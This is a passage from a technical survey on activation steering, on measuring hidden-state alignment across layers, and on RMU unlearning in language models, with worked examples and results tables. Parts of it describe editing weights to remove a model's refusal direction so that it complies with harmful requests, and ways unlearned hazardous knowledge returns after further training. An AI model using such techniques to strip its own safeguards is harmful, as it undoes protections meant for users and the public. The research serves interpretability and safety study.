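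Part of the result follows from adding the same vector at every position. Attention weights add up to one, so if the vector changes every value by the same amount c, the weighted average also changes by c, whatever the individual weights are. Normalisation scales c differently at each position but keeps its direction the same. Each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up attention, therefore adds a vector with its own fixed direction to the stream. This argument doesn't apply to a vector added at only a few prompt tokens, like the one Bao and colleagues tested. Its effect on the answer depends on how much weight attention gives to those tokens, so the small loss in the table may not carry over.

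The fixed vectors from the heads can be more informative than the steering vector itself. Under the logit lens, one trained vector for Gemma 2 2B gave tokens with no recognisable connection to refusal, but the contributions it produced in individual later heads gave words such as "forbidding", "never" and "safety". At least one head did the opposite and removed harm-related content during steering.

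Cheng and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of connections between components that could carry the effect. About 10% of Gemma's connections, 11% of Llama's and 8% of Qwen's recovered 85% of the effect. In Gemma and Llama, they repeated the search for two trained refusal vectors. The cosines between the three vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but their sets of connections overlapped by about 90% or more, and each set worked well for the other vectors. A random set twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. A low cosine between two vectors is therefore weak evidence that they work through different parts of the model. The study covers only refusal and one layer per model.

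The effect of a vector added at the penultimate layer is simpler to test, because only one layer follows. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sinii and colleagues inserted their vector at different points in the last layer. Adding it after the whole layer lost much of the gain, while adding it between attention and the MLP kept more than half. Adding it to the values of a single head recovered the rest of the gain, but adding it to any one head's queries or keys had little effect. A new vector trained for the point between attention and the MLP matched the original, with an average score of 38.8%. In Llama-3.1-8B, bypassing attention in the same way kept about 70% of the gain, and no single head explained the rest.

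### How the output changes with the coefficient

The response curve is simplest in a model with no later layers and no normalisation. Steering then multiplies each token's probability by e^(αs), where s = w · v, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A token gains probability as long as its s is above the current probability-weighted average of s over all tokens. As α grows, probability moves to tokens with high s, which raises this average. A token whose s starts above the average but is not the highest therefore gains probability at first and loses it later.

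Suppose three tokens have s = 0, 1 and 2 and start with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The second token's probability rises to 32% at α = 2.25, then falls to 6% at α = 5, where the third token's is 94%. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that most tokens rise and then fall in this way in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those within it, and where they peak depends on the prompt. There may therefore be a useful range between too little and too much steering, but one coefficient will not suit every prompt. The researchers checked the predictions on eleven language models.

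Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe steering as a change in the model's prior belief. In their account, a model assigns some initial probability to a concept, such as a psychopathic persona. Examples in the prompt provide evidence for the concept, while steering changes the initial probability. With p for the probability of an answer that fits the persona and N for the number of examples, the prediction is

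log( p / (1 − p) ) = aα + b + γN^k

The constants a, b, γ and k come from fitting the model's answers, with k below 1 because each further example adds less. Equal steps in α add equal amounts to the log-odds of p on the left side, so p follows an S-shaped curve. If p starts at 5% and each step adds 3 to the log-odds, p rises to about 51%, then 95%, then 99.8%.

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and five personas, each with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, half of which had "yes" as the answer that fit the persona. The researchers varied the coefficient over 33 values from −10 to 10 and the number of examples from 0 to 128. Within a moderate range of coefficients, up to 3 or 1.5 in either direction depending on the persona, predictions for held-out coefficients correlated at 0.98 with the model's average answers. The correlation was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B. For personas that the 8B model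 already tended to adopt, it was 0.87.

Because the correct answers are split evenly between "Yes" and "No", a fixed push towards "Yes" would help on half the questions and hurt on the other half. Later layers must therefore combine the vector with the question, which makes the result informative about the indirect path. The good fit is weaker evidence for the idea of belief. Any mechanism that changes the difference between the two answers' logits in proportion to α would give the same S-shaped curve. The researchers also fitted averages, which can hide very different responses to individual questions.

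At large coefficients the curve broke down and p went to 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. The two-prompt calculation would suggest this, because a model that gives the same answer to every question fits the persona on exactly half of them.

### Angle and length

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the change in the hidden state's angle with v from the change in its length. They studied seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using data on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. They first trained linear probes to detect these concepts and found that the information was in the angle. Probes on hidden states scaled to length one did about as well as probes on the original states, while probes given only the length stayed near chance.

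They then compared two ways of reaching the same cosine with v. If h = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and the target cosine is 0.8, adding 2.33v to h gives (5.33, 4), which has length 6.67. Rotating h without changing its length gives (4, 3). Rotation therefore reduces the part perpendicular to v from 4 to 3, while addition leaves it at 4.

At high target cosines, rotation raised perplexity much more than addition did and caused a larger loss on MMLU. Aparin and Gaintseva tested the effect of length by rotating the states to a cosine of 0.7 and then multiplying them by 1.2. Perplexity was lower than with rotation alone by a factor of about 1.8. The scores for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Keeping the original length is therefore not always safest. Scaling states back to their original length after adding a fixed vector made little difference.

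Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state leaves more room for information other than the concept. A simpler possible explanation is that length determines how far later layers can move the steered state. Each layer normalises its input, so multiplying all the states by 1.2 does not change what the next layer computes, but makes its output smaller relative to the stream. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only one layer per model, three quarters of the way through.

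### Fixed shifts and weight updates

Unlearning changes a model's weights, whereas steering does not. If unlearning changes a weight matrix W to W + ΔW, the matrix's output for an input h changes by ΔW · h. This change depends on h, while a fixed steering vector is the same for every input.

The simplest weight change has the form ΔW = u bᵀ, which shifts the output for an input h by (b · h)u. The direction u is fixed, but the size of the shift depends on the input through b. With u = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the input (3, 4) gets a shift of (4, 0) and the input (3, 0) gets none. The best single vector for both is the average, (2, 0), which is too small for the first input and too large for the second. An unlearning method needs a shift that varies with the input in this way to separate the forget set from the retain set.

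*First-Order Steering* (2026) computes a fixed vector from LoRA adapters, which are compact weight updates that researchers train in place of full ones. It takes the derivative of a layer's hidden state with respect to the adapter's strength, and chooses the vector with the smallest mean squared distance from this derivative over many inputs, which is the derivative's mean. The more the derivative varies between inputs, the less accurately the mean describes the derivative for any one input.

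Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out how closely the two kinds of change can match inside an MLP. Many current models use a gated MLP, which computes

W₃( φ(W₁h) ⊙ W₂h )

where φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A small change to W₁ or W₂ and a small change to h have effects of the same form. To first order, they match if the shift δ satisfies W₁δ = ΔW₁h and W₂δ = ΔW₂h, though one δ may not satisfy both. A change to W₃ acts after the nonlinear step, and in general only a shift added after the MLP can reproduce it.

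Changing an MLP's weights changes what the MLP adds to the residual stream but not what was already there. An adapter that acts on the stream after the layer receives only the sum of the two, so it can't treat them separately unless they lie in different directions. Adila and colleagues conclude that the two methods can express different functions.

In their experiments, adapters whose shift depended on the input came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, for four models and six tasks. Fixed vectors at every layer did less well:

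| Model | Fixed vectors | Smallest input-dependent adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −4.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −3.4 | −2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −0.9 |

The numbers are average differences from full fine-tuning, in percentage points. The adapters in the right-hand column shift each layer's output along one direction by an amount that depends on the hidden state, as u bᵀ does. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, Gemma-3-1B scored 74.2% with fixed vectors, 83.1% with these adapters and 83.3% with full fine-tuning.

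Fixed vectors can thus reproduce much of fine-tuning's effect on test scores, but this doesn't show that fine-tuning shifts hidden states by the same vector for every input. Adila and colleagues trained their vectors to score well, not to copy the fine-tuned model's hidden states. A single vector describes the weight change well only if the hidden states of the original and fine-tuned models differ in a similar way across inputs. The mathematical match also holds only for small changes, and the experiments covered ordinary tasks, not unlearning.

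### Weak and reversed responses

A vector can have little effect because of the layer where the researcher adds it. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained vectors at layers 23 and 24 raised the average score to only about 21%, compared with 36% at layer 22 and 38% at layer 25. Sinii and colleagues traced this to the normalisation at the input of layer 25. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) attributes failures to layers where information is present but not aligned with the output, or where small disturbances have unpredictable effects. In Gemma-2-2B, its measure of alignment with the output was zero up to layer 15 for all five families of concepts, although a nonlinear probe could detect one family well at layer 5. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless steered refusal successfully at layer 15 of the chat version of that model. Refusal was not one of the five families, so the results don't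 contradict each other, but later layers can evidently use a vector that the output matrix cannot yet decode.

The effect of an added vector also depends on the model and the text it has already written. Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect of steering in Phi-4-mini-instruct, and could not tell whether the vectors were poor or the model represented the concept differently. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that refusal in reasoning models also depends on the intermediate steps these models write before they answer. In one test on an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, steering reversed refusal in only 39% of cases.

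A vector can also have the opposite of its intended effect. When Sinii and colleagues added vectors trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size and family, it scored lower than it did without steering. The drop was about a third as large as the gain from vectors trained on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself.

Reversal can also happen within one model, even without any response from later layers. In the three-token example, the token with s = 1 gained probability at first because most of the probability was on the token with s = 0. If another prompt starts with probabilities of 1%, 50% and 49%, the average of s is already 1.48, and adding the same vector with α = 1 lowers the second token from 50% to 27%. The effect on this token reverses even though the vector's dot product with the token's column is the same on both prompts.

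## Measuring the alignment of hidden states with a direction across layers

Researchers test how closely unlearning resembles steering with a fixed vector by comparing the unlearned model's hidden states at each layer with a direction or with the original model's hidden states. These measurements can give conflicting results because each depends on a different property of the hidden state.

Suppose a hidden state has length 10 and is perpendicular to a direction v. One layer adds 6.5v or 20v to it. Later layers write only in directions perpendicular to v, until that part of the state has length 40. The last column of the table compares the state with what it would have been at the same layer without the added vector, assuming that the later layers write the same in both cases:

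| Perpendicular part | Added vector | Length | Projection on v | Cosine with v | Cosine with the unshifted state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5v | 11.9 | 6.5 | 0.545 | 0.838 |
| 10 | 20v | 22.4 | 20 | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| 40 | 6.5v | 40.5 | 6.5 | 0.160 | 0.987 |
| 40 | 20v | 44.7 | 20 | 0.447 | 0.894 |

### Cosine and projection

With ‖h‖ for the length of h, and a v of length one, the cosine is

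cos(h, v) = (h · v) / ‖h‖

In the example with 20v, the cosine similarity with v falls from 0.894 to 0.447 only because later layers lengthen the hidden state without removing anything along v.

The fall in the cosine does affect the next layer. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, point out that each layer normalises its input, so its computation depends far more on the hidden state's direction than on its length. Apart from learned scaling factors, normalisation gives every d-dimensional state a length of √d. The layer's input then has a component along v equal to √d times the cosine, so halving the cosine halves that component.

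The projection, h · v, stays at 20 throughout. This number is hard to interpret alone, because 20 is large relative to a state of length 22 but small relative to one of length 400. Ordinary hidden states may also have some projection on v before unlearning. Subtracting the original model's projection on the same input removes this starting value.

Neither the cosine with v nor the projection onto v detects effects of v that have moved into other directions. If one layer responds to v by adding a perpendicular vector w, and a later layer cancels v, both measurements fall to zero, but w can still change the output.

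### Length by layer

*LayerRoPE* (2026) describes how the length of hidden states often grows by several orders of magnitude between the embeddings and the final layers, even without steering. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), this happens when the layers' outputs point partly in the direction of the current residual stream.

This growth can change cosines considerably. In GPT-2, the average hidden state grows in length from 35 to 379 across the layers, according to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026). If the perpendicular part in the example grew proportionally, from 10 to about 108, the cosine after adding 20v would fall from 0.894 to 0.18.

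A sudden jump in length is easier to interpret than gradual growth, because it suggests that a large vector is added to the residual stream at that layer. The research note *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* found such a jump at the layer RMU targeted. But length does not measure direction. For example, adding 20v to the state −10v gives 10v, which has the same length and points the opposite way.

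### The same input in two models

A researcher who doesn't know the direction in advance can run the same input x through models A and B and compute

cos( h_A(x), h_B(x) )

at each layer. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, did this for TOFU questions, using Qwen2.5-7B before and after unlearning. They preferred the cosine to centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that compares the overall structure of two sets of hidden states and is less sensitive to a component that all of them share. CKA does not show how far each individual question moved. It would also miss a fixed steering vector completely, because adding the same vector to every state leaves the differences between the states unchanged.

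The cosine between two models' hidden states measures how much the state's direction changed, but not which direction it moved towards. It can also rise again while the shift persists. In the example, it rises from 0.447 to 0.894 as the component perpendicular to v grows, although the two states still differ by exactly 20v. Two models whose states differ sharply at layer 8 and look similar at layer 25 have therefore not necessarily converged.

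The length of the difference, ‖h_B − h_A‖, stays at 20 and avoids this problem, but it has another. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) tested a rule based on ratios of such lengths on models whose contents he knew. The rule failed because the ratio measures how far hidden states moved, not whether the information in them changed.

Xiang and colleagues also warn that a high cosine doesn't show that a model retrieves or uses the same facts. In their experiments, higher cosines correlated with better answers, which they treat as suggestive rather than causal evidence.

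These comparisons require two models with a common origin. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds. At the token with the most extreme values, the three largest coordinates were different in every version. Independently trained models can use their coordinates differently, so a low cosine between them is weak evidence about their knowledge. A TOFU reference model fine-tuned from the same pretrained model is a reasonable comparison, but one pretrained from scratch is not.

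### How much of the shift is common to all inputs

Let Δᵢ be the second model's hidden state on input i minus the first model's. Xiang and colleagues write this difference as g + εᵢ, where g is the same for every input and εᵢ is specific to one. If g is the average difference, the εᵢ average to zero, and the mean squared length splits into two parts:

mean of ‖Δᵢ‖² = ‖g‖² + mean of ‖εᵢ‖²

This gives a simple ratio, which Xiang and colleagues do not compute themselves:

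common share = ‖g‖² / mean of ‖Δᵢ‖²

The share is 1 if every input shifts by the same vector, and 0 if the shifts cancel out. It is 9/10 for the shifts (3, 1) and (3, −1), and 9/25 for (3, 4) and (3, −4). Both pairs have the same difference in means, (3, 0), but this vector describes the individual shifts well only in the first pair.

The share is too high when there are few inputs. If N shifts of equal length point in unrelated directions, the expected share is 1/N, which is 0.05 for 20 inputs and 0.2 for 5. Because the formula squares the lengths, a few very long shifts can also determine the result.

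The share can be low even when unlearning shifts every question on a topic by the same vector. If all biology questions shift by (4, 0) and all computer security questions by (0, 4), the average is (2, 2) and the share is 8/16, or 0.5. Computed separately for each topic, the share is 1. A high share may also not be specific to the forget set, since unlearning may have moved all inputs in the same way. Computing the share and the length of g on the retain set would show whether it did.

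### Chance levels for random directions

In a space with d dimensions, the squared cosines of a vector with d mutually perpendicular directions add up to one. For a random direction, the squared cosine is therefore 1/d on average, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size. That size is 0.025 for GPT-2-XL, which has 1,600 dimensions, and 0.016 for a model with 4,096.

In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 is more than six times the typical chance value, so it is very unlikely to be an accident. It may still be unimportant, because only 1% of the state's squared length (the squared cosine) lies along the direction.

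### The component that hidden states share

The value 1/√d is too low a baseline for comparing two real hidden states, because hidden states tend to point in similar directions whatever the input. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports this pattern in 169 last-token vectors that represent demographic groups. The length of their average vector was 0.950 times the average of their lengths, a ratio that would be near zero for random directions and 1 for identical ones. At layer 17, the median cosine between two of the vectors was 0.90.

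Xiang and colleagues therefore also measured pairs of unrelated questions. These pairs scored high too, so the researchers interpreted only differences between layers and between models, not the absolute values.

The baseline can change with depth, so even differences between layers need care. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* measures how far the average hidden state for each token type in GPT-2 lies from the overall average. This distance is about 0.8 times the length of the overall average in early and middle layers, and 0.3 times at the last layer. If two tokens deviate from the average by r times its length, in directions perpendicular to it and to each other, their cosine is 1/(1 + r²). By this rough calculation, unrelated tokens would have a cosine of 0.61 in the middle of the model and 0.92 at the end. An increase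 in alignment across layers could therefore come entirely from the overall average that the hidden states share.

Centring subtracts the average hidden state from each state before computing cosines, which removes the component the states share. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), centring lowered the cosine between the average states of successive periods from about 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39.

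Centring also changes the baseline. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if K centred vectors have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(K−1), whatever the data. For example, it is −1 for two vectors and −0.25 for five. Centred vectors add up to zero, so on average they must point away from each other. An average pairwise cosine near this value is therefore no evidence that the model has learned to separate the inputs.

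Centring can also remove useful information. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, it raised the overall correlation with survey data from 0.185 to 0.301 at layer 17, but lowered the correlation within each of the three types of group tested. The risk is greater in a study of unlearning, because centring each model's hidden states on that model's own average over the forget set removes g, the shift that a steering vector would produce. Subtracting the original model's average from both models keeps g.

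### Random vectors with positive entries

The chance level of 1/√d does not apply to RMU's target. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) describes the target as a random unit vector, with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, multiplied by a coefficient. Two such vectors point in similar directions because all their entries are positive.

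Their expected cosine is easy to calculate. Let x and y be independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Each has a mean of 1/2, so their product has a mean of 1/4, while x² has a mean of 1/3. Two vectors of d such numbers have a dot product of about d/4 and squared lengths of about d/3 each. Scaling the vectors to length one does not change their cosine, which is

(d/4) / (d/3) = 3/4

This 0.75 is calculated from how RMU draws its vectors, not measured on a model. In 4,096 dimensions, almost any two such vectors would have a cosine within 0.015 of 0.75.

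The vectors are similar because each has a cosine of about 0.866 with the direction in which all entries are equal, and 0.866² is 0.75. If a researcher estimates a shift from an RMU model and finds a cosine of 0.75 with a target vector, the reason may be only that both have mostly positive entries. A fresh vector drawn in the same way as the target is a suitable control, because its cosine with the shift should be clearly lower if the model moved towards the actual target. A control with both positive and negative entries, such as normally distributed ones, would have a cosine near zero with the target and make a weak match look strong.

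The cosine between an ordinary hidden state and the target depends on how positive the state's entries are, so the figure of 0.75 does not apply to it. The original model's hidden states on the same inputs provide the baseline for this cosine.

### Token positions and layer numbers

Studies differ in which hidden states they measure. Dang and colleagues average over all the tokens of a text, while Xiang and colleagues and the note on RMU use the last token of the prompt. These results are not directly comparable, because averaging cancels part of what distinguishes the tokens and leaves the component they share. For example, two unrelated tokens with r = 0.8 have a cosine of 0.61 by the formula above. If two texts each consist of 20 such tokens, and all the deviations are unrelated, the cosine between their averages is 0.97.

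*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) provides evidence for this effect by comparing two versions of a score for how well neighborhoods of hidden states match across languages. Centring changed the highest score by at most 0.010 for individual words, but by up to 0.127 when the researchers averaged over sentences.

A shift at the last token is more likely to affect the first word of the answer than a shift elsewhere. However, it gives less information about earlier positions, where the model may process the name or topic it should have forgotten.

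Layer numbers can differ by one for the same hidden state. The note on RMU gives the target layer as 8, meaning the input to layer 8, while the original code gives 7, meaning the output of layer 7. Kaleem counts from 0, so the last of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers is layer 11. A mistake of one layer matters most where the shift begins, because the cosine with v may be near zero at one layer and high at the next.

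Errors in preparing the input can affect results more than unlearning does. Kaleem batched prompts of different lengths and padded the shorter ones on the left. GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each position, and his program did not correct the position numbers for the padding. One correct answer had a probability of about 2% in the padded batch and 99.9% when he ran the prompt alone. After he fixed the error, the original model's accuracy on the forget set rose from 0.38 to 1.0. He also removed a start token that he had included when recording hidden states but that had not been used in training.

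### The first token

In GPT-2, the hidden state at the first position has a length of about 3,000, compared with about 87 at other positions. McClendon and colleagues explain that when no earlier token is useful, attention goes to a token with little content, usually the first. A few coordinates of that token's hidden state reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size.

When Kaleem applied RMU to GPT-2, almost all of the training went into moving the hidden state at the first position. RMU minimises the squared distance between hidden states and the target vector, and the first hidden state has a length of about 3,000, compared with about 87 for the others. Its squared length is therefore about 1,200 times theirs, and in a 20-token prompt it accounts for about 98% of the total. After training, the model still answered every question about the forget set correctly, while its perplexity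 on ordinary text rose.

Kaleem then excluded the first position and any padding from the loss. This solved the problem, but accuracy on the forget set stopped at 0.99, because the forget and retain prompts shared templates and the two parts of the objective pulled the same tokens in different directions. Restricting the loss to the last prompt token and the answer, and moving it to a later layer, was still not enough on GPT-2, but it worked on the larger Qwen3-0.6B after 1,000 steps.

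The first token distorts measurements in the same way. In an average over 20 tokens, it contributes a vector of length 150, while the other 19 together contribute at most 83, so the average points mostly in the first token's direction. Since the first position cannot receive information from later ones, its hidden state is identical for all prompts that start with the same token, and unrelated prompts get a cosine close to 1. Excluding the first position usually solves this, but McClendon and colleagues found that the extreme values are not always there, so they look for the position with the largest values in each model.

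### When behavior returns and the direction does not

Even a correct measurement of alignment may not predict a model's behavior. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) built steering into the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit weakened or removed the refusal direction, so that the models complied with harmful requests. The other strengthened a direction for short answers.

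They then trained each edited model further in one of two ways, which gave 20 runs. Supervised fine-tuning used a large set of example answers, of which about 0.1% were refusals. Reinforcement learning used a reward model that gave low scores to harmful answers. To measure how much of the edited direction came back, they computed

recovery = ( ‖vᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖vᵀW_edited‖ ) / ( ‖vᵀW_original‖ − ‖vᵀW_edited‖ )

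where W stands for the matrices that write to the residual stream. A value of 0 means that the weights write as little along v as they did right after the edit, and 1 means that they write as much as before it. For the edit that strengthens a direction, 0 likewise means no change since the edit. The table shows averages over the five models, with refusals as a share of 100 harmful requests and answer length in tokens:

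| Edit and further training | Original | Edited | After training | Recovery of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, supervised | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.0102 |
| Refusal, reinforcement | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.0053 |
| Short answers, supervised | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 0.0004 |
| Short answers, reinforcement | 107.8 | 60.7 | 59.4 | 0.0001 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the refusal edit had lost 69% of its effect on average, but only about 1% of the direction had returned. Across all runs, the average recovery was 0.004, and no run exceeded 0.02. Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along v as along random directions, but in the runs with complete removal, these changes had a cosine of only 0.071 with what the original weights wrote along v.

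The correlation between the return of the behavior and the return of the direction was 0.23 (p = 0.32). This is weak evidence that the two are independent, because with 20 runs the 95% interval extends from about −0.24 to 0.61, and the runs share the same five models. The size of the direction's recovery is more convincing evidence. The direction recovered by 0.005 under reinforcement learning, where almost no refusal returned, and by 0.010 under supervised fine-tuning, where a large amount returned.

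The three Llama models provide the clearest evidence, because Glass and colleagues removed the refusal direction v from them completely. In these models, any later component along v counts towards recovery, even if it is unlike the original. Refusal rates still rose from 0.01–0.08 to 0.45–0.63. In the other two models, Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B, the researchers only weakened the direction. These models regained even more of their refusal behavior, but part of it may have come from what was left of v.

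Glass and colleagues measured weights rather than hidden states, so they did not show how the cosine with v changed on actual prompts. They suggest that the models refuse through other pathways after fine-tuning, but they did not trace any. Removing v again from the fine-tuned models would test this directly, because any refusals that remained could not depend on v.

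## Unlearning by training hidden states towards a fixed random vector

The edits by Glass and colleagues changed what a model writes along one direction on every input. RMU also builds a fixed vector into the weights, but trains the model to write that vector only on forget data. Li and colleagues designed RMU to make hidden states on hazardous texts hard for later layers to process.

### The algorithm

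The researcher first draws a random vector u with entries between 0 and 1, scales it to length one and keeps it fixed throughout training. The researcher also chooses a layer and a coefficient c. Each training step runs forget texts and retain texts through the model, and runs the retain texts through a frozen copy of the original model as well. With h for the trained model's hidden state at one token in the chosen layer, and h₀ for the original model's, the loss is

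mean over forget tokens of ‖h − cu‖² + α · mean over retain tokens of ‖h − h₀‖²

The first term pulls hidden states on forget data towards cu. The second term, multiplied by the retain weight α, keeps hidden states on retain data close to their original values. Gradient descent changes only the MLPs in the chosen layer and the two layers before it. The loss does not depend on later layers, which saves memory.

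For Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 32 layers, the usual settings are layer 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1200. Dang and colleagues trained for 500 steps in batches of four texts. The training alternates between biology and computer security to unlearn both.

For the forget data, Li and colleagues used the research papers from which the WMDP biology questions came, but not the questions themselves, and computer security documents from GitHub, also without the WMDP questions. For the retain set, they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also prepared retain sets of harmless texts on biology and computer security, but RMU worked better with Wikitext.

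The table gives their settings and the accuracy in percent before and after unlearning:

| Model | Layer | c | α | WMDP-Biology | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1200 | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1600 | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |

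Unlearning lowers accuracy more in related subjects than on MMLU overall. Yi-34B's accuracy fell from 57% to 22% on virology and from 84% to 46% on computer security, but only from 89% to 84% on college biology. When Li and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B to unlearn law, its score on the law questions fell from 57% to 28%. Its score on jurisprudence, which the training was meant to preserve, fell from 71% to 37%.

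### Length and direction

An earlier version of the method used a steering vector that pointed towards the hidden states of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues then found that a random vector of the same length worked equally well, and concluded that the method works by making hidden states longer, whatever their direction. In Yi-34B, hidden states on hazardous texts grew much longer after about 200 steps, while those on harmless texts from the same subjects stayed roughly the same length.

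Each layer normalises its input, so length alone can't be the explanation. But adding a vector ten times as long as the hidden state makes the normalised input point almost entirely along that vector, whatever its direction.

The direction has to stay the same during training. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, trained Zephyr-7B's hidden states towards h₀ + cu, the original hidden state plus a long random vector. With a fixed u, the average WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. When they drew a new u at every step, it fell only to 53.1%, and the hidden states had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with those of the original model. This happens because the average of a changing set of targets minimises the squared error, and random directions average to zero, which leaves h₀.

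RMU's random vectors have only positive entries, so their average has a length of about 0.87 rather than zero. A version of RMU that redrew u at every step would therefore still push hidden states far from their original values.

### When the model writes the vector

The two terms of the loss conflict wherever the same context occurs in both sets, as the opening words of a text often do. Suppose a context occurs r times as often in the forget data as in the retain data. If training could set its hidden state freely, the loss would be smallest at

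h = h₀ + r/(r + α) · (cu − h₀)

With α = 1200, the hidden state for a context that is equally common in both sets moves less than a thousandth of the way to cu. It moves halfway if the context is 1,200 times as common in the forget data, and 91% of the way if it is 12,000 times as common. Real training changes only three MLPs and stops early, so it won't reach these values exactly. But the loss clearly favors a model that leaves hidden states nearly unchanged unless the text is very likely to be forget data, in which case it writes almost the full vector.

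*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes RMU models as highly sensitive to keywords, with behavior resembling a step function. A hazardous concept in the prompt distorts the hidden states of all later tokens but can't affect those of earlier ones. Unlike a steered model, an RMU model has therefore learned when to add the vector.

### A common shift and a loss of differences

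Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split RMU's forget loss into two parts. With h̄ for the average hidden state over the forget tokens,

mean of ‖h − cu‖² = ‖h̄ − cu‖² + mean of ‖h − h̄‖²

The first part falls when the average hidden state moves towards cu, and the second falls when the hidden states become more alike. Adding the same steering vector to every state can bring the first part to zero but doesn't change the second. If both parts reached zero, the later layers would receive the same state for every forget token and could not produce different answers to different questions.

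A low loss does not show that training has removed the differences between hidden states. For example, if two hidden states are (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the target is (6, 0), the loss is 37, of which 36 is the squared distance between their average and the target. Adding (6, 0) to both states reduces the loss to 1 but leaves the difference between them unchanged.

Linear probes provide some evidence about the second part. Li and colleagues trained probes on half of the WMDP questions to read the correct option from the unlearned model's hidden states, and tested them on the rest. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than guessing. Adding the same vector cu to every hidden state can't cause this at the layer where it is added, because w · (h + cu) + b equals w · h plus a new constant, which a probe trained on the shifted states can learn. If a probe could read the answer from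 the original hidden states at that layer, unlearning must also have shrunk or scrambled the differences between them.

The result is uninformative for the earliest layers of Zephyr-7B because training does not change the layers before the fifth, so a probe that fails there would also fail on the original model. Li and colleagues suggest that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, since it changes only three layers. Further training on the computer security texts restored the WMDP-Cyber score of an unlearned Mistral-7B, but those texts contain the forgotten material, so the model may have learned it again.

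### Less confident answers

Dang and colleagues' theory starts from the assumption that RMU turns the hidden state at every forget token into cu + ε, where ε is small random noise with a normal distribution. With g for the remaining layers, J for their Jacobian at cu and W for the output matrix, the logits are approximately

W g(cu) + W J ε

The logits are then also normally distributed, so Dang and colleagues infer that an unlearned model produces random logits and answers with low confidence. They expected a larger c to increase the randomness.

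To test this, they gave Zephyr-7B the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and computer security, let it generate 30 tokens for each and recorded the highest logit at every step. They compared the original model with RMU models trained at layer 7 with c = 1, 2, 5 and 10. After unlearning, the highest logits were generally lower and varied less, and their distribution was close to normal.

The lower values are consistent with reduced confidence, but the theory does not predict them. It implies that the logits are near W g(cu), a fixed vector that could still strongly favor one token. The probability of the chosen token would also have been a better test of confidence than the highest logit, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

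The argument about c has another problem. Dang and colleagues note that the variance of cu grows with c², but this is the variance between different draws of u, and a trained model uses only one draw. Among inputs to the same model, only ε varies. Since each layer normalises its input, the same noise matters less when cu is longer. For example, noise of length 1 is 15% as long as cu when c is 6.5, but only 1.5% when c is 65. If the noise stays the same size, a larger c should make the logits more similar across forget inputs. The keyword effect also contradicts the assumption that every token in a forget text moves to cu, though it may still hold at the last token, which produces the answer.

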